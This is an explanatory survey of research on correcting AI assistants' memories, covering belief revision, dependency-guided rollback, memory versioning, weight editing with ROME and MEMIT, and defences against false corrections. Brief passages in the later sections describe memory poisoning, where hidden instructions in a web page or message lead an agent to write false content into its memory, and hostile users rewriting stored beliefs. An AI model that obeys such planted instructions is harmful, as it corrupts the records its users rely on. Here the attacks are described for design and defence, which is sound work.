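A conclusion can still be true after the reason for it is withdrawn. If an agent estimated a user's groceries at $60 because it thought she ate meat, the estimate may still be right if she doesn't. It can therefore make sense to check a withdrawn conclusion before discarding it for good.

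### Choosing which belief to give up

Following reasons forward shows what depends on F, but not whether F is the belief to withdraw. The AGM theory of belief revision addresses that choice. Its name comes from Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, who published it in 1985. It describes three operations on a set of beliefs, K:

- Expansion adds a belief.
- Contraction removes a belief and loses as little else as possible.
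- Revision adds a belief and keeps the set consistent.

To revise K with a new belief a, one first removes whatever contradicts a and then adds it:

revised K = (K contracted by not-a) + a

*Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026) notes that contraction removes a belief without asserting its opposite. A user who deletes "User is vegetarian" from her assistant's memory has made a contraction, while a user who tells the assistant that she eats meat is asking for a revision.

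Logic often allows several ways to restore consistency. Suppose the assistant believes that the user is vegetarian and that Friday's steak was for her. It can give up either belief. AGM theory settles such cases by ranking beliefs by "epistemic entrenchment" and giving up the less entrenched one. Doyle points out that many things can affect the ranking, such as a belief's recency, specificity and probability, and the authority of its source. These factors can conflict. The steak order is more recent, but the user may have stated her diet herself.

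According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision*, the standard theory assumes that the belief set K already contains everything that follows logically from it, which no real memory store could. The article also describes the recovery postulate, a much-debated rule under which removing a belief and then putting it back restores all the original beliefs. That would suit a user who deletes a memory by mistake, but the assistant could do it only if it had kept a copy of everything it withdrew.

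AGM theory doesn't record reasons, and Gärdenfors thought it didn't need to. In his example, someone believes that it is raining, that Oscar wears his hat when it rains, and that Oscar is wearing his hat. If they give up the belief about rain, they should keep the belief about the hat only if Oscar would wear it anyway. Gärdenfors showed that the entrenchment ranking can contain this information.

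He also argued that keeping track of sources takes far more work than it is worth, because people seldom have to withdraw the justification for a belief. Doyle replied that this argument included no comparison of the work involved. When no reason depends on the absence of a belief, the time needed to update beliefs from their reasons grows at most with the cube of the number of beliefs, while updating from a ranking can take exponential time. A ranking that held as much information as the reasons would take about as much work to keep up to date.

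Gärdenfors's argument is weaker still for an assistant. Entries in its memory go out of date and some were never true, so users will often have reason to withdraw one. Software can also record the source of a conclusion when it saves the conclusion. It is harder to ensure that the recorded source is the one the model actually relied on.

### Rolling back an agent's work

*From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* applies these ideas to an agent that has already given a wrong answer. Its method, dependency-guided rollback, starts from a list of the faulty memories, which somebody else has to supply. It then works in five stages:

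1. It builds a graph from the agent's log. The graph includes the user's messages, the memories, and the agent's claims, plans, tool calls and answers, with links showing what each one used.
2. It follows the links forward from each faulty memory. A step that merely came later doesn't count as affected.
3. It keeps an affected step or memory if evidence from outside the affected part of the graph also supports it.
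4. It deletes the faulty memories. It also quarantines derived memories that have no other support and repeat a detail from the fault. An auditor can still read these, but the agent can't retrieve them.
5. It reruns the affected steps that the final answer needs, and writes a new answer.

In one customer-support case, the agent had correctly noted a refund window of 30 days, but a later memory update produced a summary that changed it to 45. Tracing the error forward led to 21 items, including five memories. The correction method deleted the bad summary and reran the update, and the agent told the customer 30 days. The method kept four other memories because they had independent support.

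A shopping case shows why deletion isn't always enough. A false price of $88.67 at one shop made another shop's price of $66.95 look like the lowest. Deleting the false price would have left the agent with no price for the first shop. The rollback method ran the price comparison again, found the first shop's true price, $63.99, and chose correctly. All six alternatives in the study failed on this case.

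The main test had 150 cases in shopping, travel and customer support. The researchers planted corrupted values, outdated entries, another user's details and distorted summaries. In the strongest alternative to rollback, a language model wrote a repair plan from the log and the list of faulty memories. With GPT-4o as the underlying model, rollback corrected 85.3% of the answers and the model-written plans corrected 77.3%. Rollback also needed 41.8% fewer model calls.

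### Answers that are right only once

The researchers then loaded each repaired memory into a fresh agent and asked the final question again. Of the answers that rollback had corrected, 26.6% were now wrong or incomplete, compared with 12.1% of those that the model-written plans had corrected. The counts below are calculated from the study's percentages.

| Method | Corrected at first | Failed when asked again | Right both times | Model calls per case |
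|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollback | 128 | 34 | 94 | 5.7 |
| Repair plan written by a model | 116 | 14 | 102 | 9.8 |
| Rollback that reruns nearly every step | 126 | 9 | 117 | 24.0 |

Rollback does best if the user needs the right answer only once, but the other two methods leave the agent with a better memory if she will ask again. Rollback still uses the fewest model calls per lasting repair, about nine, compared with 14 for the model-written plans and 31 for the fuller rerun.

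The difference comes from what each method reruns. Rollback marks an affected step as invalid but doesn't rerun it unless the current answer needs it. If a step that isn't rerun should have saved something for later, the memory store still lacks it. Rerunning nearly everything fills more of these gaps, at about four times the cost.

Outdated entries caused 25 of rollback's 34 failures. Rollback corrected 32 of the 34 answers in this group, but 25 of those 32 (78.1%) failed the second time. The researchers had created these cases by keeping an old entry active and removing the newer one that should have replaced it, so deleting the old entry left nothing in its place. This probably explains much of the recurrence. For the other three kinds of fault combined, nine of 96 corrected answers failed the second time.

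These figures give a rough estimate of s, the chance that a fix lasts, because they come from automatic repairs to planted faults. Rollback's overall rate of 73% is close to the 70% assumed for the former vegetarian, but her error is an outdated entry, and for those the rate was only 22%. At that rate, a correction would save her about eight minutes on average instead of 25.2, so she wouldn't spend 20 minutes on it.

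The trade-off may also be peculiar to GPT-4o, by far the oldest of the three models in the study. The other two gave different results:

| Underlying model | Rollback: right both times | Model-written plan: right both times |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94 of 150 | 102 of 150 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100 of 150 | 99 of 150 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 93 of 150 | 74 of 150 |

Rollback had a recurrence rate of 9.1% with Gemini and 6.1% with Qwen, both lower than the rates for the model-written plans. Each result comes from a single run, so the one-case difference with Gemini is not meaningful. A further test used 50 tasks adapted from another benchmark, most of them with several faulty memories. Rollback corrected 68.0% of the tasks, compared with 54.0% for the next best method, and 5.9% of its corrections failed later. But the only errors in these tasks were corrupted values, which never recurred in the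 main test.

### Partial support

The test for independent support is lenient. A step is kept if one unaffected source supports even part of it. If the assistant had concluded "Suggest quiet vegetarian restaurants", the method would keep the whole conclusion because the user's complaint about the loud steakhouse supports "quiet", even though it doesn't support "vegetarian".

In the 150 cases, 141 of the 143 suspect derived memories passed this test, and the method quarantined none. It worked mainly by deleting the faults it was given and rerunning the steps that had produced them. The results are therefore weak evidence that it can clean up derived memories.

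Removing the test raised immediate recovery to 88.0% and barely changed recurrence, which was 26.5%. It also increased model calls by 14.2% and lost 1.4% of the good memories. Treating every memory reachable from a fault as suspect had fairly small drawbacks here, but it could do more damage in a store where years of conclusions depend on a few facts.

A system can also mark a memory as doubtful without removing it. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, describe their method as truth maintenance for memories written in ordinary language. It gives each record one of four labels: active, needs verification, historical only, or superseded. If a user moves from Sydney to San Francisco, the system labels the Sydney record superseded but can still use it to answer questions about where she used to live. It may label a conclusion based on that record as needing verification, which lowers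 the conclusion's rank in searches about the present.

On 300 test questions, the full method gave three wrong answers. When Wang and colleagues stopped it from passing doubt on to dependent records, it gave 11, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. They also supplied the links between records themselves, so the test doesn't show that a system could find those links in ordinary notes.

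### Missing links

Rollback requires provenance, a record of what the agent derived from what. Zhao and colleagues measured the effect of missing a little of that record. Their method, MemoRepair, first withdraws everything derived from a bad entry so that the agent can't use it during the repair. It then rebuilds what it can from the remaining evidence and tests each replacement. MemoRepair puts a replacement into use only if it passes and any affected records it was built from have been repaired too.

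If the provenance is complete, no affected record can slip through, simply because of how the method works. The researchers then removed a small share of the links:

| Links missing | Affected records still available to the agent |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.6% |
| 1% | 17.7% |
| 2% | 34.2% |
| 5% | 61.8% |

Small gaps add up quickly because a missing link can hide every record beyond it. The figures are close to what we would expect if each record depended on the bad entry through a chain of 19 links. With 1% of links missing, all 19 would be present 0.99¹⁹ ≈ 83% of the time, so 17% of records would be missed. Real records needn't form such long chains.

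For an ordinary assistant, the gaps are probably much larger than 1%. If the former vegetarian copied her assistant's shopping list into a notes app, no link would connect the copy to the entry about her diet. Cleaning up the memory store also doesn't change anything that training has put into a model's weights, and editing the weights has side effects.

MemoRepair fails to restore many of the records it withdraws. On a benchmark of agents using software tools, it restored 45.1% of the records it considered for repair after a correction, but only 22.4% after a deletion. On a benchmark of longer tasks, the figures were 33.1% and 5.1%. Unlike a deletion, a correction supplies a new fact to rebuild from. A user is therefore more likely to keep her meal plans if she tells the assistant what she eats now than if she only deletes what it had wrong.

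Attempting every possible repair on the first benchmark restored few more, raising the figures only to 48.8% and 24.6%. MemoRepair skips repairs whose value doesn't justify their cost, which cut the cost of repairs on that benchmark by 34–43%.

### Working out a conclusion again

An agent can know which conclusion to rebuild and still rebuild it incorrectly. *MemShift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separately tested whether an agent notices a change and whether it can work out the new value. In the paper's example, an assistant stores a list of a person's important contacts, which she defines as people she has met a certain number of times within a set period. She then changes the definition.

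One memory system never noticed such changes, and 7.5% of the affected values it gave were right. Another noticed nearly all of them and had a language model work out the values again, but only 6.7% were right. The study expresses the share of right values as

(1 − m) · r + m · a

Here m is the share of changes the system misses, r is the share of reworked values that are right, and a is the share of values left as they were that are right. Noticing a change therefore raises the chance that the value is right by r − a, which is zero if reworked values are right only as often as the old ones.

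The four open-weight models in the study, all fairly small, got at most 25% of these values right, while exact calculation got at least 91%. Having the model write a short program to calculate the value from structured records closed most of the gap. A Claude model that could see all the relevant records also came close to exact calculation.

These values required counting and filtering across many records, which small models do badly. Taking "meat-free" off a shopping list is much easier. The result probably matters more for conclusions such as "She usually eats out on Fridays", which summarise months of behaviour.

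### Errors that stay in the conversation

A wrong answer can also influence what the user asks next. If an assistant tells a user that her flight leaves at six when it leaves at four, she may ask which train would get her to the airport by five. Her question is based on the mistake, and the assistant may save it again.

In *When Errors Become Memories*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) separated these two routes by planting an error in the third turn of simulated conversations and letting it enter the agent's memory, the user's next question, or both. With Qwen2.5-7B, the error appeared in 58% more of the agent's ordinary replies in the next turn than without the planted error. Twelve turns later, the difference was 4 percentage points. But the error lasted longer in memory, and direct questions could still elicit it, so a user might wrongly think it was gone.

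To test repairs, the researchers waited until the third turn after the error, then replaced the memory, the conversation or both with versions from a clean run, in which the error never occurred. The table shows how much more often the agent repeated the error in answer to direct questions than it did in the clean run.

| What they restored | Remaining effect (percentage points) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
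| Nothing | 17.8 | – |
| Conversation | 12.9 | 27.5% |
| Memory | 5.3 | 70.2% |
| Both | 0.3 | 98.3% |

The reductions from the two separate repairs add up to nearly the reduction from making both, which suggests that each repair removed a different part of the problem. Repairing memory had the larger effect, which is consistent with the tests of Hermes and OpenClaw, where editing the notes helped more than taking a claim back in conversation.

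Users don't have a perfect copy of what their assistant's memory would have been without the error, so these figures are closer to an upper limit than a forecast. The closest users can come to restoring both the memory and the conversation is to correct the memory and start a new conversation. Even that may not be enough with an assistant like ChatGPT, which can draw on past chats.

Whether the error lasted also depended on the type of memory. It gradually faded when the agent kept rewriting a single summary, but stayed when the agent stored each exchange as a separate entry. Repeated rewriting damages good memories, as the visual-puzzle experiments showed, but it can also gradually remove false ones.

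### When nobody identifies the fault

Rollback and MemoRepair both start from an entry that somebody has already identified as wrong. *MemDoctor* examines errors that nobody has identified. The researchers planted 133 false values in an agent's memory of long conversations with text and pictures, then let the conversations run to the end. In 80% of cases the false value was still there, even though the agent had been updating its memory throughout.

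The agent gave a wrong answer in 45% of these cases, compared with 2% after a harmless edit that only reordered sentences. In 97% of the wrong answers it quoted an affected record as evidence, so someone who checked the answer against the memory would have found that the two agreed.

A false value raised the failure rate by 68 percentage points when no other record or picture contained the true value, and by 10 points when one did. That other source has to be independent, since a false value can spread to several records.

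The method finds faults by working backwards from the answer. It checks whether the agent misread the records it retrieved, then whether its search missed a record, then whether an update lost something, and finally whether the agent recorded the fact wrongly in the first place. It repairs the stage where it finds the fault and answers again. On 1,711 questions, this corrected 94 of 467 wrong answers but made 44 of 1,244 right answers wrong.

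Feedback helped the method find and repair failures. In a separate test on 247 planted failures of various kinds, it could make up to five attempts and was told whether its answers were right. It found the faulty stage in 67% of cases and recovered the right answer in 62%. A user can give this kind of feedback by saying "That's wrong", which takes far less effort than finding the entry herself. With false values, the method still mostly identified the answering stage as faulty, because the record it cited seemed to support the answer. The researchers discarded each repair before the next question, so the results don't show whether the repairs would last.

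### Actions that have left the system

Rollback restores an agent's records but doesn't undo its actions outside them. If the assistant has already ordered a month's supply of tofu, deleting "User is vegetarian" won't cancel the order, and rerunning the step that placed it could buy a second month's supply. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* therefore requires tools that can be reset or safely run twice, or a separate action to compensate for the original, such as cancelling the order.

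Some actions have no such remedy. If the assistant has wrongly told a dinner host that the user eats no meat, it can send a correction, but the host may already have cooked. The graph would at least contain the message, so the assistant could give the user a list of everything it had sent or ordered because of the wrong belief, but she would still have to decide which items were worth correcting.

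## Editing records, files and model weights directly

In the tests of Hermes and OpenClaw, editing the agent's notes worked better than retracting a claim in conversation. How much work an edit takes, and what it leaves behind, depends on where the agent stores the belief. Changing "User is vegetarian" takes seconds in a database or a text file. Changing it in a model's weights requires specialised software and can damage unrelated knowledge.

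### Records in a database

Suppose a memory store has a record that reads "User is vegetarian", but the user now eats meat. The software can overwrite the text, delete the record, or keep it and mark it as replaced by a new one.

| Edit | What the agent finds afterwards | Lost information |
|---|---|---|
| Overwrite | "User eats meat" | What the record used to say |
| Delete | Nothing about her diet | What the record said, and that it was wrong |
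| Mark as replaced | "User eats meat", with a link to the old record | None |

Overwriting an entry takes one command and leaves no gap, but it erases the old text, so nobody can look it up if the edit was a mistake. Many stores also file each entry under a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and searches compare those numbers. If the software changes the text without recalculating the numbers, a search may miss the corrected entry.

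After a mistaken record is deleted, the writing step can save the same mistake again from an old conversation, much as a deleted penicillin-allergy label can return to a medical record. If the software instead keeps the record and marks it as replaced, it can check new entries against it and detect a belief the user has already withdrawn. But every search must then exclude replaced records, and a single search that misses one brings the old belief back. Marking also doesn't suit someone who wants sensitive information gone, because the text is still there.

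### Files that keep their old versions

Claude Managed Agents is an Anthropic service for running agents. The online guide *Claude Managed Agents* dates the public beta of its memory feature to 23 April 2026. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* describes a memory store as a collection of text documents that the agent sees as a folder. The agent reads and writes them with the same tools it uses for other files. A store can hold up to 2,000 documents.

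Every change to a memory document adds a version to its history. According to Anthropic's technical reference *Memory Versions*, the history records who performed each operation. The versions outlast the document, so a developer can recover a document that the agent has deleted. There is no restore command, so to roll back, the developer lists the versions, fetches the last good one and writes its text back as a new version.

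In Anthropic's example, a correction replaces "Always use tabs, not spaces" with an instruction to indent by two spaces. To keep one person's correction from silently erasing another's, the edit request can include a fingerprint of the text the editor last read. If another session has changed the document since then, the fingerprints don't match and the edit fails, so the editor has to read the new text and try again.

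Keeping old versions conflicts with removing private information. Anthropic handles this with redaction, which lets a developer erase the content of an old version while keeping the record of who changed it and when. To redact the current version, the developer first has to write a new one or delete the document.

Rollback has a time limit, because Anthropic may delete versions of a file after 30 days, although it always keeps the most recent ones. If an agent rewrites a file every day and the user notices an error after two months, the last good version may be gone unless the developer exported it. Rolling back a file also removes any good entries the agent has added since that version, which is a reason to follow Anthropic's advice to use many small files. Rollback changes only that file, so the developer has to find any other affected files herself, unlike with dependency-guided rollback.

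These tools are for developers. Someone using an app built on the service can correct only what the app allows. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* reports that Netflix's agents carry over corrections people make during a conversation, but gives no figure for how often those corrections last.

*Memory Sandbox* (Huang, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2023), an earlier design, gave similar controls to ordinary users. It turns each piece of a conversation into an on-screen object that the user can edit, delete, reorder, or drag into another conversation. The model receives what the user sees. The user can also ask for a summary of several objects and click on it to see the originals.

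Memory Sandbox also lets a user hide an object from the model without deleting it. A user who keeps getting meat-free restaurant lists could hide the remark about her diet, ask again, and restore the remark if the list didn't change. She would then know whether the remark was the cause. Most coding-agent users in the MemoSync interviews couldn't work out this kind of cause. Memory Sandbox was a prototype, and its designers left user testing for later.

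### Changing a fact inside a model

A model's weights have no separate entry for each fact, so an editor first has to find where the model stores the fact. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, did this by running a model three times on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it should complete with "Seattle".

1. In a normal run, they recorded the model's activations, the numbers it computes for each word at each layer.
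2. They added random noise to the numbers for "Space Needle", which usually made the model get the city wrong.
3. They kept the noise but put back one recorded activation. If "Seattle" became likely again, that activation carried information about the city.

Across 1,000 statements, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one activation in a middle layer, at the end of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of the effect came from the layer's feed-forward network, which processes each word's numbers separately.

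Meng and colleagues then built an editing method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). It treats a grid of weights in one of these networks, W, as a lookup table. A key k, which stands for the subject, produces a value v, which carries what the model knows about the subject, so that Wk ≈ v. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME does the following:

1. It computes the key for "Space Needle", k\*, as an average over several texts that end with the name.
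2. It searches for a value v\* that makes the model answer "Paris" while changing as little as possible what the model says the Space Needle is.
3. It changes the weights so that k\* produces v\*:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ

C describes how keys are usually distributed, estimated from Wikipedia text, and Λ is scaled so that Ŵk\* equals v\* exactly.

Other subjects use the same weights, so an edit can change their values too. In the simplest case, C has no effect and every key has length 1. A subject whose key has no overlap with k\* keeps its old value, but if the overlap is 0.6, the subject's value moves 60% as much as the Space Needle's did. The matrix C is meant to limit this interference for the keys the model normally uses. A small leftover shift may do no harm after one edit, but the shifts from thousands of edits can add up.

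*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022), by some of the same researchers, introduced MEMIT, which edits thousands of facts at once. It spreads the changes over several layers and optimizes the trade-off between storing the new facts and preserving the old ones. The table shows the results of adding 10,000 facts to GPT-J, a model with six billion weights.

| | Edited facts right | Right when rephrased | Unrelated facts right |
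|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 26.4% | 25.8% | 27.0% |
| ROME, one fact at a time | 21.0% | 19.6% | 0.9% |
| MEMIT, all together | 96.7% | 89.7% | 26.6% |

Editing facts in a model's weights takes fairly little computation. *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) reports that 10,000 MEMIT edits took about nine hours on GPT-J and 3.6 hours on a LLaMA model, or roughly one to three seconds per fact. Most of the difficulty comes from the edit's effects on the rest of the model's knowledge.

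### Related facts that don't follow

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) uses "ripple effect" for the other facts that an edit should change. It presents six tests, illustrated here by an invented edit that gives the musician Prince a brother called Nicholas Carminowe.

| Test | Question after the edit | Should the answer change? |
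|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Who is Nicholas Carminowe's sibling? | Yes |
| Compositionality I | What do Prince's siblings do for a living? | Yes |
| Compositionality II | Who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Yes |
| Subject aliasing | Who are Prince Roger Nelson's siblings? | Yes |
| Preservation | Is Tyka Nelson still Prince's sibling? | No |
| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | No |

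Three editing methods were tested on five models, using a benchmark of 5,000 edits. The methods were good at changing the targeted fact but did badly on most of the benchmark's six tests. Results were better on larger models. Edits to well-known subjects produced more logical errors, perhaps because the model stores more facts that depend on the edited ones.

One reason may be that ROME changes what the model looks up for "Prince", but a question about Nicholas Carminowe starts from a different key, which the edit leaves unchanged. Questions that need several steps also give the model more chances to use an old fact. *RIPPLECOT* (2024) reports that edited models do worst on two-step questions and that performance falls as the number of steps grows, though *ChainEdit* (2025) describes logical generalisation as the hardest category.

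Putting the new fact in the prompt, without changing the weights, gave the best results. An ordinary memory store does this when it puts "User eats meat" in the context. The model can then work out what that fact implies each time it recommends a restaurant, writes a shopping list or suggests a recipe. After a weight edit, the model might correctly answer that the user eats meat but still plan her a meat-free week.

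### Realistic tests and long series of edits

Early studies made weight editing look more reliable than it is. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) edited models to fix their wrong answers to questions such as who the photographer Grete Stern married. On one model, six methods succeeded 38.5% of the time on average, compared with about 96% in earlier reports. ROME and MEMIT did better than average, at 58.5% and 55.2%.

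Much of the gap came from how earlier researchers scored answers. Their tests fed the model the correct answer piece by piece while it was responding. If it began with the wrong first name for Stern's husband, the test supplied "Horacio" before scoring the surname. The tests also cut the output off at the length of the correct answer, which hid anything false the model generated after that point. When Yang and colleagues removed these aids and made 1,000 edits one after another, the average success rate fell to about 10%.

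*Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared weight editing with SCR, which stores new facts as text and retrieves the relevant ones for each question. The table shows the results for a small reasoning model. AlphaEdit is a newer weight-editing method designed to confine each change to directions that existing knowledge doesn't use.

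| Method | Edited facts right, single edits | Edited facts right, successive edits | Related questions right, successive edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 36% | 1% | 0% |
| AlphaEdit | 43% | 46% | 8% |
| SCR (text retrieval) | 85% | 90% | 45% |

Editing a model's weights can damage skills unrelated to the edited facts. After ten ROME edits, the model's average accuracy on mathematics fell by 2.7 percentage points, and after 100 it was close to zero. AlphaEdit left mathematical ability nearly intact, so this collapse isn't inevitable. But the model edited with AlphaEdit scored only 8% on related questions, which means it could rarely use the new facts.

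Researchers disagree about why edits damage a model. Ren and colleagues point to directions in which a model's activations normally vary little. If a direction usually varies by 0.01, an edit that shifts it by 0.02 is small in absolute terms but twice the normal variation. In *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead found that repeated edits disrupt the dominant directions of the weights. Protecting those directions helped in tests of up to 20,000 edits. Both accounts could be right, since one concerns activations and the other weights.

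Whether edits are made one at a time or together also matters. In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (November 2026), Liu, Liu and colleagues found that MEMIT and AlphaEdit both failed after about 2,000 edits made one at a time, while editing all the facts together still worked at 10,000. The weights can grow in proportion to the number of edits if a method ignores earlier ones, and methods that protect earlier edits slow this growth but don't stop it.

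Liu and colleagues solve the problem by keeping two running totals over all the edits so far. After each new fact, they use these totals to calculate the weights that a single joint edit would have produced. The match is exact when the method edits one layer, or several layers independently. The algebra implies that, in principle, subtracting an edit's contribution from the totals and recalculating the weights would also undo it, but this would need a record of each edit.

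This method prevents collapse, but its edits still aren't precise. After 10,000 successive edits, the model Qwen3-8B got 91.3% of the edited facts right, and its score on a general knowledge test was only two points lower than after 1,000. But on the same set of facts, it answered 49.0% of rephrased questions correctly and kept its original answers to only 8.8% of unrelated ones. The last figure was already 11.3% after 1,000 edits, so it probably reflects the method or the test more than the number of edits. On a second set of facts, the scores were 84.5% for rephrased questions and 37.2% for unrelated ones.

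Most of these experiments used models with about eight billion weights or fewer, and much larger models may tolerate editing better. In *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025) tested methods on more than 500,000 questions drawn from real changes to Wikidata, a public database of facts. Retrieval could do better than specialised editing, and so could ordinary further training combined with a technique for merging models.

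### Why user facts stay outside the weights

Even perfect weight editing would be a poor way to store personal memories, because one set of weights typically serves many people. To store one user's diet in the weights, a company would need separate weights for her or a small add-on loaded only for her conversations. Such add-ons exist, but they may not handle a steady stream of changes. In *Beyond Memorization* (2025), a study of medical facts, a common add-on method called LoRA did well on single updates, but its accuracy fell to nearly zero after 50 to 100 updates.

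The one real advantage of trained-in memories would be faster answers. Ren and colleagues found that editing weights takes longer than updating a retrieval store, but retrieval slows each answer and weight edits do not. For a fact that rarely changes and that the assistant uses constantly, the slower edit could be worthwhile.

Storing facts about a user in model weights would make wrong ones hard to correct. A user who is no longer vegetarian, for example, couldn't open a list and delete a line. She would have to ask the company to change the weights, then test the result by asking questions. To be 95% confident that the old belief affected fewer than one food question in 20, she would need 59 answers in a row without a sign of it. With a text file, she could confirm that the stored belief is right by reading one line, though the model might still misuse it.

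Editing weights also creates no change history unless someone writes one. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows that the simple mathematical form of a ROME edit lets an investigator identify the edited layer and the kind of relation changed. That could help detect tampering, but it is a poor substitute for a log of the old text, the new text and who made the change.

### Cheap edits and false corrections

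Anything that makes corrections quicker also makes it easier for a mistaken or malicious person to introduce errors. Anthropic warns developers that a web page or message can contain hidden instructions that lead an agent to write false content into its memory, which the agent will rely on in later sessions.

A system can require more evidence for some corrections than for others. The system described in *Truth for Believable AI* (Cochinescu, 2026) gives each stored belief a confidence between 0 and 1. If the confidence is below 0.75, the system accepts a user's correction without further evidence. At 0.75 or above, it accepts the correction only if a separate collection of documents supports it. The system logs every decision, and it admits an error to the user only when the log contains a matching change.

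Cochinescu tested this with a very small language model and 60 facts about geography. Simulated users made both true and false corrections.

| Correction concerns | True corrections accepted | False corrections accepted |
|---|---|---|
| A fact not yet in the store | 93 of 93 | 62 of 62 |
| A stored belief | 12 of 27 (44%) | 19 of 131 (15%) |
| Total | 105 of 120 (88%) | 81 of 193 (42%) |

The totals overstate how readily the rule accepts true corrections to stored beliefs, because they include cases where the store held nothing about a fact and the system accepted whatever the user said. The system rejected more than half of the true corrections that contradicted a stored belief. The gap between 44% and 15% also depends on the documents, which covered 34 of the 60 subjects and were mostly up to date.

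Whether the rule is worth using depends on how many corrections are true. The test used far more false corrections of stored beliefs than true ones. If 95 of every 100 corrections were true, then at the test's rates the rule would block about four of the five false corrections, but also about 53 of the true ones.

Cochinescu concedes that a hostile user can still rewrite any weakly held belief without support, even when the documents contradict the change. The design may also make the damage harder to repair. The system stores an accepted correction with a confidence of 0.85, which is above the threshold, so if someone replaced a weakly held true belief with a false one, the next user would need documents to correct it. An honest user's typing mistake would have the same effect.

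The rule works worst for personal facts. If an assistant had stored "User is vegetarian" with 0.9 confidence, a user who had since started eating meat would need a document to prove it, and no such document is likely to exist. A better rule would depend on who is making the correction and what it is about, as well as how confident the system was before.

### Who may edit a shared memory

When colleagues share an agent, permissions determine who can correct its memory. On Anthropic's service, a developer can give an agent's session read-only access to a memory store. Anthropic suggests a read-only store for the whole organisation and a separate store for each user that the agent can read and write. An agent tricked by a malicious web page could then corrupt one user's notes but not the organisation's.

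The developer sets these permissions for a whole store, not for each entry, and sessions get full access by default. A team that wants the finance director to control budget decisions while everyone edits the style guide needs two stores. Each session can use up to eight stores, so it is practical to assign separate owners to a few kinds of information, but not to every fact.

Restricting access brings back the problem with bug reports, since an employee who finds an error in the read-only store has to persuade its owner to fix it. The alternative is to let everyone edit and rely on rollback. If approval would catch every wrong edit, open editing still costs less overall when

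w · (D + U) < A

Here w is the share of edits that are wrong, D is the harm a wrong edit does before someone notices, U is the work of undoing it, and A is the work of approving one edit. Suppose approval takes three minutes, 5% of edits are wrong, each wrong edit wastes 20 minutes, and undoing it takes two. Open editing then loses an average of 1.1 minutes per edit, less than the three minutes approval takes. If the entry is a supplier's bank details and a wrong edit takes 2,000 minutes to sort out, the average loss is about 100 minutes per edit, and approval is well worth the time.

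Version history lowers U, but for bank details nearly all the cost is in D. To lower D, somebody has to notice the bad edit quickly. An audit log helps because a store's owner can read the day's changes instead of the whole store, as Wikipedia's editors do with recent changes. The log also records which agent session made each edit, so after finding one false entry she can check everything else that session wrote.

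## Preventing and revising errors without the user

Every correction so far has depended on somebody noticing an error and deciding to deal with it. An assistant could spare its user some of that work by asking before it saves a belief, letting old beliefs expire, retiring a belief that newer evidence contradicts, or rewriting its memory in the background. Asking would not have prevented the error about the former vegetarian, because she was still vegetarian when the assistant saved that belief and would have confirmed it.

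### Asking before saving

A write-time check is a test that a belief must pass before the agent saves it, and the most direct check is to ask the user. Asking is most useful for standing permissions. Hermes and OpenJarvis recorded between a fifth and nearly two thirds of ignored proposals as settled. A question such as "Should I always accept invitations when you're free?" would probably have caught most of these errors.

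For ordinary facts, the questions can take more time than they save. Suppose each takes five seconds to answer, 9% of new entries are wrong (the share of doubtful entries in the donated ChatGPT histories), and one wrong entry in ten would go on to waste 20 minutes. A user who caught every mistake would then save

0.09 × 0.1 × 20 minutes ≈ 11 seconds

per question. She has to catch nearly half of the mistakes to come out ahead, which may be difficult when ten out of every eleven answers are "yes". No published study seems to measure how soon people stop reading such questions, although the developers who used MemoSync for a week were already asking for fewer.

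The trade-off looks much better if the assistant asks only about doubtful entries. A language model's ratings of the ChatGPT entries agreed with human checks about 94% of the time, so an assistant might be able to rate its own new entries and ask about the three in 32 with weak support. Each question could then save two minutes on average, and the user would still benefit if she caught only one mistake in 20.

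People also differ in how much asking they will tolerate, and an assistant could remember each user's tolerance. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) benchmarks memory for preferences about how an agent behaves. In its scripted change events, a user sees the agent do something and then states a new rule in their own words. It tests the affected behaviour an hour before the change and again at the end, while every other preference stays the same.

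### Expiry dates

An expiry date limits how long the agent relies on a belief without fresh evidence. It suits temporary facts. For example, ChatGPT's note that a user has a persistent cough would do little harm if it expired after three weeks. In the office example, where 100 errors built up, tripling the monthly expiry rate would halve that number.

But expiry also deletes true entries, and when the facts rarely change, most of the entries it deletes are true. If 1% of users change their diet each month, 0.99¹² ≈ 89% of diet entries are still right after a year, so a one-year limit would delete about eight correct entries for each wrong one. Checking an old entry with the user makes more sense than deleting it, ideally just before the agent uses it. A user who is about to book a restaurant can easily answer "Are you still vegetarian?" and has a reason to read the question.

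A belief's age is a weak sign of whether anything has contradicted it, and the nearest evidence on forgetting by age isn't encouraging. In *TEPA*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of keeping a memory up to date on a public benchmark where later facts replace earlier ones. A memory that kept everything answered 58.3% of questions correctly, compared with 58.0% for one that kept only a window of recent entries and 51.0% for one that ranked entries by recency. Replacing each fact when a newer version arrived gave 89.0%.

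### Retiring a belief that has stopped working

Replacing a fact is harder when nobody states the new one. In the main test by Zhou and colleagues, an agent works through 160 tasks, choosing a software tool for each. It can't see which tool is right, so it saves what worked and tries it again next time. Partway through, the right tool changes without notice. The table gives success rates over 50 runs for the phase when the change was complete.

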